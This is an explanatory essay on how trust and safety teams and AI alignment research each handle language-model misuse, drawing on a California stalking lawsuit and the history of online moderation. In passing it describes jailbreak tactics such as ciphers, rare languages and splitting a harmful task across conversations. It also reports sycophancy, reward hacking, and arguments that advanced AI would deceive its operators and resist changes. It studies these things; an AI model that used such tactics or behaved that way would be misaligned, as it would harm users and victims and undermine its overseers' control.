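# How trust and safety and AI alignment came to share the misuse of language models

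## Two communities and one problem

A large language model is a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and to write prose or code on request. At least 700 million people a week use the leading AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 independent experts helped to write. Some of those people want help with fraud, harassment or more serious harm, and two professional communities now work to stop them. Trust and safety teams, inside companies that run online services, set rules for users and find, judge and stop abuse. AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems try to do what their designers or operators intend. The two communities developed separately, and they still tend to ask different questions about the same event.

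If a man asks a chatbot for a week of text messages that will frighten his former partner, a trust and safety specialist starts by asking whether the request breaks the company's usage policy (its published rules on what customers may do with the model), whether his account has asked for such things before, and whether the woman is in danger. The answers help the company decide whether to warn the man, ban him or call the police. An alignment researcher starts with the model and asks what the developer trained it to do with such a request, whether the training holds when the wording is unfamiliar, and whose wishes the model follows when the user and the developer want different things. The company uses those answers to change how it trains its next model.

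A similar case reached court in April 2026, when a woman in California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that her former boyfriend used the company's GPT-4o model to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She also claims that OpenAI wrongly left his account open, which is a trust and safety question, and that the model fed his delusions, which is an alignment question. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

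### The terms

"Trust and safety" names both a field of study and the teams who do the work. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), which draws on interviews with 47 practitioners, quotes a definition of the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, "often using products the way they are designed to work". The last part of that definition fits chatbots well, since the man in the example uses a writing tool to write, without breaking or hacking it. Shulruff and Menking also note that most people in the profession are not content moderators, contrary to a common impression, and that their work extends to marketplaces, dating apps, gig work and location trackers.

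Alignment is a much narrower idea than the word suggests. The clearest definition comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition is about motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes H likes them is still aligned.

The definition does not require H to want anything decent. If H is the man, an aligned chatbot writes the frightening messages as well as it can, but if H is the company, which forbids harassment, an aligned chatbot declines. So whether a refusal counts as a success of alignment depends on who the operator is, which Christiano's formula does not specify. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they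 mean future systems that outdo people at every kind of intellectual work. They argue that a system that faithfully pursues human goals will pursue malicious ones too. They think present systems may have the same problem, with less at stake.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. "AI safety" is a looser term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to cover malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay on the history of the two words, notes that many people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing human extinction.

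### Misuse, misalignment, accidents and structure

A useful classification of these harms predates chatbots. In 2019 analysts mostly sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories left too much out. They describe misuse as unethical use by people. The clearest cases involve malice, such as making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording) for political disruption. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

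Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, where a technology changes people's incentives in a way that leads to harm, even though nobody abuses it and nothing malfunctions. For example, if AI lets one state track another's missile submarines, the second state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis because it fears losing its power to retaliate. The resulting war need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a cause structural if changing one agent's behaviour would barely have lowered the risk.

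This scheme has no separate category for misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its designers or operators did not intend, so misalignment would presumably count as an accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, splits the accident category in two. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent; their example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that it does not know needs maintenance. The division depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues concede they use very broadly. They make the split because defences against a hostile person differ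 from defences against a hostile system, and ordinary safety engineering deals with much of the rest.

Real cases usually fit more than one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with a structural cause. The California complaint also fits more than one category. A man who spreads false psychological reports about a woman is misusing the model, but a model that endorses his delusions also has a fault, which banning him would not fix. The *International AI Safety Report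 2026* lists such pandering, known as sycophancy, among the recognised side effects of training on human approval.

### Where a service can step in

A company that runs its own model has several chances to stop the man. The first comes before the model is trained, when developers can filter the training data, for instance by removing virology papers that would help someone work with a dangerous pathogen. Filtering is expensive and makes errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim supplement to the international report, found signs that it works better against complex tasks such as weapon development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text. It would do almost nothing about the frightening messages, because a model that can write a love letter has most of the ability it needs to write a menacing one.

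Developers therefore also train the model in how to respond. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people rated better. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a set of slides for a Stanford course that counts four communities around AI harm rather than two, lays out the steps:

1. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same prompt, and human raters mark the better of each pair.
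2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score well with the reward model, then repeats the cycle as more ratings come in.

If raters regularly prefer a polite no to a page of threats, the model learns to decline, which researchers call a refusal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaces many of the human ratings with ratings from an AI evaluator that applies written principles, so human raters see less of the disturbing material.

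Refusal has two weaknesses. The first is that the model has only the conversation to go on, and a novelist may want exactly the messages that the man wants. The second is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks put the request into cipher or into a language rare in the training data; others break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, which put the success rate at about half when a skilled attacker had ten tries. Those figures don't show whether an angry man with no technical skill would give up at the first refusal or rephrase once and get what he wants.

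A company can also run classifiers alongside the model. These are separate programs that label a prompt, a reply or an account as breaking a rule or not. A classifier can block the man's request before the model answers, or catch the answer before he reads it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. According to Stamos, a safety model of this kind takes up to 16% of the computing power OpenAI uses to serve its users. Classifiers also block too much. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both loosened restrictions on chemical, biological and nuclear topics after finding that the restrictions stopped legitimate work.

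Enforcement means acting against a user or account that breaks the rules, for example with a warning or a ban. It can draw on the account's history, which a single exchange doesn't show. It also resembles older trust and safety practice more than the earlier steps in the sequence do. According to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), that practice depends on both labour-intensive investigations by experts and automated moderation.

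The California case shows how much can depend on those experts. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, and that a human reviewer judged this a mistake and restored the account the next day. The account's logs held a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. In November, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, the woman sent OpenAI an abuse report, which the company acknowledged was serious, but she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026. OpenAI, however, said that it first learned of the situation on April 8 and suspended the account then, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).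 Five days later, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May. If the complaint is right about August, a person overruled the automated flag, and no improvement in the model's training would have corrected that decision.

A ban removes one account on one service. To act against the man, the company has to report him to an outside body such as the police. The woman's suit includes a claim for failure to warn, alleging that OpenAI alerted none of the people named in his chat logs. Companies also report to regulators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents. Such reports may help regulators learn about patterns of harm, but they are unlikely to help someone in the woman's position in time.

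### What a download removes

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run the model without the developer's oversight. If the man runs such a model on his own computer, no classifier screens his chats unless he installs one. The developer has no account to suspend and no record of his chats to pass to the police.

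A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is stored in the parameters, but users can undo it with some further training. Data filtering also survives the download and is harder to reverse, so Stamos's slides are slightly too bleak in listing refusal training as the only safeguard left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that removing harmful examples from the training data resists malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. How much protection is lost therefore depends on the harm. A well-filtered open model may keep a real defence against someone trying to make biological weapons, but it keeps very little against the man who wants to frighten his former partner.

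Developers cannot recall a released model either. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down versions that people have modified for harm, which hinders casual users, but copies remain elsewhere. The best open-weight models are also capable, less than a year behind the best closed ones according to the international report. Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

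### Three views of who owns the problem

People who work on misuse disagree about whose job it is, and three views recur.

- Misuse is platform abuse, something people do to other people through a product, and it belongs with the teams who already handle such abuse.
- Misuse is a different problem from alignment, because a model can do just what its operator wants and still cause harm.
- Catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, belongs to AI safety, and the rest belongs to ordinary policy enforcement.

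Individuals often hold more than one of these views. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment, as the second view does, and then confine their paper to harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, which is close to the third. Yet the safeguards they list against misuse include monitoring users and restricting access for those who repeatedly trigger alarms, both of which a trust and safety team would recognise. In a later post, Christiano distinguished alignment from its near-term applications. Stephen Casper, in reply, accepted Christiano's worry that people would come to equate alignment with inoffensive chatbots, but rejected the idea that work on existential risk is separate from work on the systems people use now.

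## Where trust and safety came from and how it works

The view that misuse is platform abuse draws on decades of practice, much of it older than the phrase "trust and safety". In the 1980s the people who dealt with online abuse were mostly volunteers, and they left much of the filtering to users. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups ("newsgroups") that two graduate students at Duke University created in 1979, readers kept a personal "killfile" of people and topics they did not want to see. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) describes how Usenet dealt with someone using the name Serdar Argic, whose software answered any mention of Turkey, even a Thanksgiving turkey, with long denials of the Armenian genocide. Administrators could have cancelled the posts, which came at about 100 a day, but Usenet's users regarded that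 as censorship. One administrator eventually created a newsgroup that cancelled the posts only for people who subscribed to it.

AOL also relied on volunteers, but it wrote the rules itself. It trained its "community leaders" extensively in its terms of service, according to Salon (1999), and some of them later complained that the company had mistreated them. Other companies used paid staff from the start. Zuckerman helped to found one of them, Tripod, which gave away homepages. People were soon filling them with pornography and pirated software. Although he was not a lawyer, Zuckerman wrote Tripod's terms of service in late 1995, and an "abuse" team inside the customer service department removed pages and cancelled accounts. Nobody at Tripod had planned for child sexual abuse images, and the FBI did not want them by email, so an employee periodically drove a stack of floppy disks 150 miles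 to the nearest field office.

Tripod's programmers were familiar with online communities that governed themselves, but they never seriously tried to let users make the rules. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci attribute this to scale (thousands of strangers were joining every day), to investors who wanted proof that a small team could run the site, and to fear of lawsuits.

### eBay and the fraud investigators

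The phrase "trust and safety" came from online auctions. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, name eBay as a prominent early user, citing a 1999 press release about its "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". The programme offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. "Trust" meant that users could trust each other and eBay, and "safety" meant keeping them from harm.

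At that point eBay still expected its users to do most of the policing. After each sale the buyer and the seller could rate each other in public, so a cheat risked his reputation with every later customer. *In Community We Trust* (Boyd, 2002) argued that this system was the real foundation of safety on the site, and warned that newer controls such as identity checks and insurance might weaken it. Boyd was a keen eBay trader as well as a communications scholar, which may partly explain his confidence. Complaints about online auction fraud to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had risen from about 100 in 1997 to nearly 11,000 in 2000, according to Harvard Law School.

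eBay responded by hiring people from law enforcement. In 2002, as Cryst and colleagues recount, it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a new "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which tried to spot fraud before the buyer's money reached the seller. The team was on easy terms with the police. According to The Nation's *Buyer Beware*, its senior counsel, who had come from the Justice Department, told an audience of law enforcement officials that they could get a seller's name, address and sales history by sending a fax, without a court order. By 2003 the payment company PayPal (2003), which eBay had bought, was also advertising its "trust and safety capabilities", by which it meant protection against fraud.

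### The freedom to write the rules

American companies could set their own rules because of a law that Congress passed in 1996, after two court decisions about their liability for what users posted. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a libel on its forums, partly because it did not review what people posted there. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy, a competing service, was liable as the publisher of everything on its site because it had deleted some posts. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) explains that a company that tried to clean up its forums now seemed to run a greater legal risk than one that ignored them.

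Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act removed that risk by providing that nobody who runs an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court read it broadly, ruling that AOL was immune from a defamation claim even if the victim had told the company about the posts. A company could therefore delete a lawful post it disliked, or leave up a cruel one, with little fear of being sued for either. Even people in the trade misread the law. Rob Chesnut, eBay's deputy general counsel and a former prosecutor, told Harvard Law School that Congress didn't want eBay to edit its site, but the sponsors of section 230 had meant to protect companies that did.

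The immunity had limits. Possessing child sexual abuse images was a crime for companies as for anyone else, and companies had good reason to obey takedown demands from copyright holders. Outside those areas, companies moderated for their own reasons. Klonick interviewed the lawyers and managers who built the early systems and found that these reasons were a mixture of American free speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility and a commercial need to give users the kind of site they expected. When Twitter's growth stalled, for instance, many people blamed its failure to control harassment.

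### From one page to eighty

The social platforms began with very few rules. In 2006 a team of ten at YouTube worked in shifts around the clock from a single page of bullet points about things like animal abuse, visible blood and nudity. Within months the page became a six-page booklet, and by 2011 it was a long list of rules and exceptions. Some of the exceptions came from particular mistakes. In 2007 YouTube took down an untitled video of a man being beaten. It restored the video after Nicole Wong, a lawyer at its parent company Google, learned that the man was an Egyptian protester and the video documented a human rights abuse.

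Facebook's early moderators followed a rule of thumb that Klonick records as "Feel bad? Take it down". This worked while the moderators and most of the users were American college students. But in 2009 Facebook began to outsource moderation through its new Dublin office, and it later set up a team in Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who ran the rule-writing, wanted any two moderators to reach the same decision about the same post, so he replaced value judgements with things a moderator could observe. A company can't tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, he said, but it can tell them to "delete photos with orange hats in them". His first draft of the rules was about 15,000 words long, and by 2018 the internal guide was more than eighty pages.

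The orange hats also show the drawback of such a rule, which removes harmless hats and leaves up ugly coats. Facebook and YouTube accepted these errors because they needed thousands of people, many of them contractors, to apply the rules quickly. Nieman Lab's *Let the community work it out* (2023) quotes a moderator in Manila whose daily quota was 25,000 pictures, or almost one a second over an eight-hour shift.

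### What changed between 2016 and 2018

For years companies kept nearly all of this secret. *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* lists some legitimate reasons, such as threats against staff and not wanting to show abusers where the limits were. Secrecy became much harder to defend from 2016. That July, a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared from Facebook and returned a few hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. Russian operatives used fake accounts to try to influence the American presidential election that autumn, and in 2017 someone leaked Facebook's training documents for moderators. Facebook published its detailed standards in 2018, according to Diggit Magazine's *Why Facebook?*.

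Congress had meanwhile begun to reconsider section 230. In 2017 the law professor Eric Goldman saw a draft bill on sex trafficking and concluded that its drafters did not know how companies moderated content. As he describes in *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)*, he responded by organizing a conference at Santa Clara University in February 2018, Content Moderation and Removal at Scale, where companies would give facts and figures on the record. It took him ten months and more than 100 phone calls to get a dozen of them to do so. The bill still became law that April, as FOSTA, and withdrew part of section 230's protection from sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. American companies otherwise kept their freedom to write their own rules.

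The conference had a more lasting effect on the people who attended it. More than 200 came, and many were clearly glad to meet others who did the same job. Goldman and two colleagues went on to found the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which opened in 2020. Its annual conference, TrustCon, began in 2022. The Stanford Internet Observatory started the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in 2021 and, as it reports in *Creating an Academic Discipline in Online Trust & Safety*, an annual research conference in 2022.

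The companies formed their own body, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, in February 2021. Its framework of good practice became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389, in June 2025. ISO's *The safe framework* (2025) gives 26 pages of recommendations on how to manage the risks of harmful content and conduct and how to assess whether an organisation does this well, but each company still decides what to forbid.

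It is debatable whether all this makes trust and safety a discipline. When the Partnership asked for comments on a glossary, an Argentine research centre on free expression replied that the term was merely "a way of grouping certain practices within private corporations" and that calling it a discipline implied a consensus that might not exist. The research also has a large gap. Knittel and Menking reviewed 75 academic works on harassment and cyberbullying in *Bridging Theory & Practice* and found none that examined posts a platform had removed. Outside researchers have mostly studied what moderators missed or chose to leave up.

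### One post, from rule to report

Suppose the man who wanted to frighten his former partner gives up on the chatbot and posts on a social network instead. He names her and writes that he will be waiting outside her office on Friday.

The company starts from a written rule. Jud Hoffman, who managed policy at Facebook in its early years, helped devise a test for credible threats with four elements: time, place, method and target. If a post specified any three, Facebook removed it and, where appropriate, told the authorities. The man's post gives a time, a place and a target, so the company removes it. If he had written only that she would get what she deserved, he would have named only a target and the post would have passed this test, although she might have found it just as frightening.

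Before anyone can apply the rule, the post has to be found. The woman or one of her friends may report it. A classifier may also flag it, if the estimated likelihood that it breaks a rule exceeds a limit the company has set. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, announced that its filters would need more confidence before removing anything, would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and would leave lesser violations until a user complained. According to Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, he acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

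If the system is unsure, the post goes to a human reviewer, who often knows very little about the people involved. Hoffman told Klonick that to judge bullying properly, reviewers would need to know the history between two people and which of them has more power, and that they could see neither. Facebook generally settled for believing any private individual who said that a post was about them and that they disliked it. Hoffman was sure that some people exploited this, and years later he still didn't know whether it had been the right decision.

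The reviewer can then choose a penalty, such as deleting the post or closing the account. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* also mentions warning screens, labels, reduced visibility and the loss of particular features. On most large services the man can appeal. A few appeals against Meta's decisions reach its Oversight Board, an outside panel that Facebook set up in 2020 and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. The board hears very few cases compared with the number of removals, so its published reasoning matters more than the mistakes it corrects. Appeals may still do some good among users whose cases never reach the board. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci cite a survey of suspended Facebook and Twitter users in which those who thought the process fair were less likely to offend again, though people who intend to follow the rules may also be more likely to call a process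 fair.

Finally, the company counts the case in a transparency report. Google began the practice in 2010 with figures on government requests for user data, and most large platforms now also publish how much they remove. Some also estimate prevalence, the share of all activity that breaks a given rule. In the first quarter of 2023, Meta acted against nearly 2.2 billion accounts and pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram.

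### Matching known images

The man's threat is new text, so the company needs a report or a classifier to find it. For an image that someone has already identified as illegal, there is a more reliable method. A hash is a string of numbers that a program computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole string, so an abuser could avoid detection by trimming the edge of a picture. PhotoDNA, the best-known program for finding child sexual abuse images, uses a more forgiving kind. In outline, the process runs as follows:

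1. A trained person confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse.
2. The program converts the image to shades of grey, lays a grid over it and works out numerical values for each square.
3. The resulting list of numbers goes into a database, which companies can share without passing the picture around.
4. When a user uploads a picture, the company's system computes a list for it in the same way.
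5. The system compares the new list with those in the database. If the difference from one of them is small enough, it treats the upload as a copy and blocks it, usually before anyone else can see it.

A resized or recompressed copy produces nearly the same list because the numbers represent the pattern of light and dark. Klonick put the known set at about 720,000 images. The method cannot detect a picture that nobody has examined, so companies still need classifiers and reports to find new abuse.

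Companies could share such a database because they had almost nothing to disagree about. The images are illegal to possess regardless of the caption or who posts them, so a match is enough to show that an image is illegal. Terrorist material was harder to judge because a news programme and a recruiter may show the same clip. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube nevertheless announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos. They began with the most extreme material and let each company decide under its own rules what to do about a match, which required far less agreement than a common policy would have.

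Hate speech offered no such starting point, because most of it is legal in the United States and the companies had no statutory definition to borrow. The same words can also be an attack or a complaint about one. Hoffman told Klonick that Facebook could not simply ban the most notorious racial slur, because a ban might be insensitive to black Americans who used the word themselves. Facebook's rules still caught people who exposed racist messages they had received by posting them, as Techdirt reports, and similar policies elsewhere silenced gay users who had reclaimed words such as "dyke". A shared list of banned phrases would have spread the same mistakes to every company that used it.

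### Customers, cases and an acceptable rate of fraud

Trust and safety took much of its thinking about harm from the older occupations that supplied its staff. More than a third of the practitioners whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed had worked in content moderation or customer service, where the work usually starts with a complaint from a particular person. Lawyers brought written rules, evidence and precedent. These habits produced a fairly concrete idea of harm. Either an identifiable person has suffered, such as a buyer who has lost money or a woman who is afraid to go to work, or a user has broken a written rule. A harm that builds up slowly across society, with no complainant and no offending post, is hard to fit into this system.

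Fraud work added the expectation that abuse would never stop. In STVP's *Coping with Fraud* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker from PayPal describes the company's "perverse symbiotic relationship" with Russian mobsters, in which each side kept adapting to the other. eBay also acknowledged that some fraud remained, and put it at about one hundredth of one percent of transactions, according to Internet News' *And the Online Fraud Goes On…*. At that rate, if all four million auctions that Boyd counted on the site at any one time had ended in a sale, about 400 would have been fraudulent. A fraud team can regard this as a good result if the number keeps falling and the victims get their money back. David Sullivan, who directs the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, takes much the same view of the whole field, which he described as "always going to be imperfect,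 but hopefully improving" in the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025).

### The case against longer rulebooks

Some of the sharpest criticism of this system comes from people who ran it. Yoel Roth, a former head of site integrity at Twitter, recalls in *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (2023) that the company had an internal "three-insult rule", under which moderators ignored mild abuse until a user had posted several insults. In 2019, after the White House complained about a celebrity's crude three-word description of President Trump, staff had to work out whether she had insulted him three times or once. Using elementary-school grammar, Roth decided that the first two words modified the third, so the phrase counted as one insult and the post stayed up.

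A more serious case came in August 2022, when the account Libs of TikTok posted what Roth calls plainly false claims of child abuse at hospitals that treated transgender children, and the hospitals received bomb threats. Twitter's policy covered attacks on transgender people but not on doctors. Roth's team argued that an attack on the doctors was in substance an attack on their patients and recommended a ban, but executives overruled them because nothing in the posts clearly broke the written rules. Roth saw this as a failure of legalism. But the executives also reasonably worried that if moderators could go beyond the written rules whenever they thought the cause good enough, users would have little protection against the moderators' prejudices.

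Ravi Iyer, who joined Meta in about 2017 and worked on moderation, reached a more radical conclusion from the company's data. He counted reports of bullying and views of posts that Meta later removed as hate speech. Those numbers fell to quite low levels, he told Frazier and colleagues, in part because Meta had defined the problem itself, and "it's easy to sort of remove the thing you define". People outside the company went on describing harms that the definitions missed. For example, one common way to stir up hatred is to publicise a real crime by a member of some group and let readers blame the rest. The report may be accurate and contain no slur, so Meta could not extend its definition of hate speech to cover such posts without banning crime news.

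The journalist Mike Masnick had already argued, in Techdirt's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, that nobody can moderate well at scale, because a large service needs fixed rules and fixed rules leave little room for context. Iyer accepts much of this and looks for ways to reduce the number of judgements a service needs to make. A service can keep new accounts from contacting large numbers of people, make profiles private by default, and recommend strangers to each other less freely. It can also change its ranking system so that posts do not spread further merely because they make people angry. When Meta cut back its moderation in January 2025, most commentators focused on the cuts, but *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (Iyer, 2025) argued that the changes to Meta's ranking algorithm would probably matter more.

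Product design probably works best against abuse that depends on volume or on reaching strangers. A limit on messages from new accounts will stop a spammer, but it will barely slow a man who wants to write to one woman he already knows. Private settings might hide her profile from him, but he could still post about her, and someone would have to decide whether the post was a threat. Iyer himself thinks some rules are necessary, for things nearly everyone agrees people should not do. Simplifying the other rules has proved difficult. Roth points out that the largest server on Mastodon, a network of independently run sites, had just 45 words of rules when Facebook had 18,882. But he also saw staff at new platforms write longer policies as soon as users demanded reasons for a ban.

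A trust and safety team can usually rewrite a policy but may not be able to make design changes, because default settings and ranking systems tend to belong to product teams, whose managers may have growth targets to meet. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said they were responsible for users' safety but had limited power over the decisions that affected it. Many of their colleagues across the industry had lost their jobs in the cuts of 2022 and 2023.

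## Where AI alignment research came from and why misuse lay outside it

Unlike trust and safety, which began with complaints from users, AI alignment began with an argument about machines that nobody had built. In 2000, while eBay was coping with its first wave of auction fraud, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says that within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that making such an AI share human values would be a problem. Most of the institute's research moved to that problem. Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", and the word "alignment" came more than a decade later.

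Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and morality. LessWrong grew out of these posts and became the field's main meeting place as a community blog. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say his writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field.

The argument reached a wider public in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Quanta Magazine explains, Bostrom built his case on two theses. One is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, so a very capable machine need not have a goal that people would think worthwhile. The other is that machines with different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) of MIRI made a similar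 point about resources in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more of them, so a superintelligent system would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. In Bostrom's best-known example, the machine's goal is to make paperclips, and whoever gave it that goal need not have wished anyone harm.

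Bostrom did consider conflicts between people. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary written for an online reading group in December 2014, explains how he divided the problem of control. A sponsor who pays for an AI project has to get its developers to do what the sponsor wants, and the developers have to get the machine to do what they want. Employers have always had the first problem. The remedies in Bostrom's chapter address the second. They include cutting the machine off from the outside world, limiting its abilities, and testing it without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses a line. The man who wants to frighten his former partner has neither problem, because he gets the threatening messages he asks for.

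A political scientist in the reading group came close to raising this, complaining that the other members kept writing "we" and "us" as if everyone who designed AI would be similarly benign, when rogue states could hire talented engineers too. The complaint was about governments, but it applies just as well to individuals such as stalkers.

### The cleaning robot

Superintelligence was an awkward subject for experiments, since there was none to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offered machine learning researchers something they could work on at once. Its six authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and they wrote about accidents instead, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They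 illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its reward is for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
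- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it has never met a pet before, and tries to wash one with soap.

In all five, the people in charge of the robot want a clean office. Nobody tells it to steal a laptop.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes deliberate misuse in a list of neighbouring topics near the end. Under "Abuse", between security and transparency, Amodei and colleagues ask how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. They give the topic one line and one reference, an open letter about autonomous weapons. A footnote distinguishes abuse from security. A criminal who fools someone else's face recognition system poses a security problem, while one who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website is committing abuse.

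"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) left misuse outside its scope, but described research on it and the other topics in the same list as urgent and promising. The paper's footnote on misuse gives the example of a criminal who trains his own system. At the time, no company ran a general-purpose chatbot for the public that a criminal could ask for help. Two of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, went on to co-write a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI.

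OpenAI, some of whose researchers had worked on the paper, explained it to the public in a post titled *Concrete AI Safety Problems*. According to the post, preventing accidents means "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do". This definition works well for the robot but badly for the man, because he actually wants the messages.

### Whose wishes count

Between 2014 and 2018 the field produced at least three definitions of alignment, which imply different answers to whether an AI that helps its operator commit a crime is aligned. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, described the whole problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". In 2018, Christiano called an AI aligned with an operator H if it was trying to do what H wanted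 it to do. He thought this was basically the same as Soares and Fallenstein's definition.

Suppose a fraudster tells a very capable model to write to a thousand pensioners and persuade them to hand over their savings, and the model tries its best. The model is not aligned by the 2014 definition, because robbing pensioners is not a beneficial goal. Running it was a bad idea by Yudkowsky's standard. But it is aligned with the fraudster by Christiano's definition. Before that definition, misuse had been outside alignment research mostly because people in the field were studying something else. Christiano's definition gave anyone who adopted it a reason to keep misuse outside the field.

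He had made the definition narrow on purpose, because he thought broader ones included problems that were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques. The narrow definition has considerable merit, since the work needed to fix an AI that ignores its operator would only help a fraudster whose AI already obeys him.

The definition is hard to apply to a commercial model because it has a single H. In a laboratory, the same people often build a system, decide what it is for and use it, so it hardly matters which of them is H. A commercial model usually has at least three parties with some claim to be H. Suppose a developer trains a model and licenses it to a company that sells an app for writing to one's partner. The company instructs the model to help with any message a subscriber wants to send. The man subscribes and asks for a week of texts that will frighten the woman who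 left him.

As before, a model aligned with the man writes the texts, and one aligned with the developer, which forbids harassment, declines. The wishes of the company in between are less clear. Its written instruction covers "any message", but its managers would presumably have made an exception for threats, if only for fear of being sued. Since the definition is about what H wants, a model aligned with the company has to guess what those managers would have said about threats if asked.

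The user's wishes should not always come last. If another subscriber asks how to cancel and the company has told the model to talk people out of cancelling, a model aligned with the company works against a customer who has done nothing wrong. The developer may have no rule about this.

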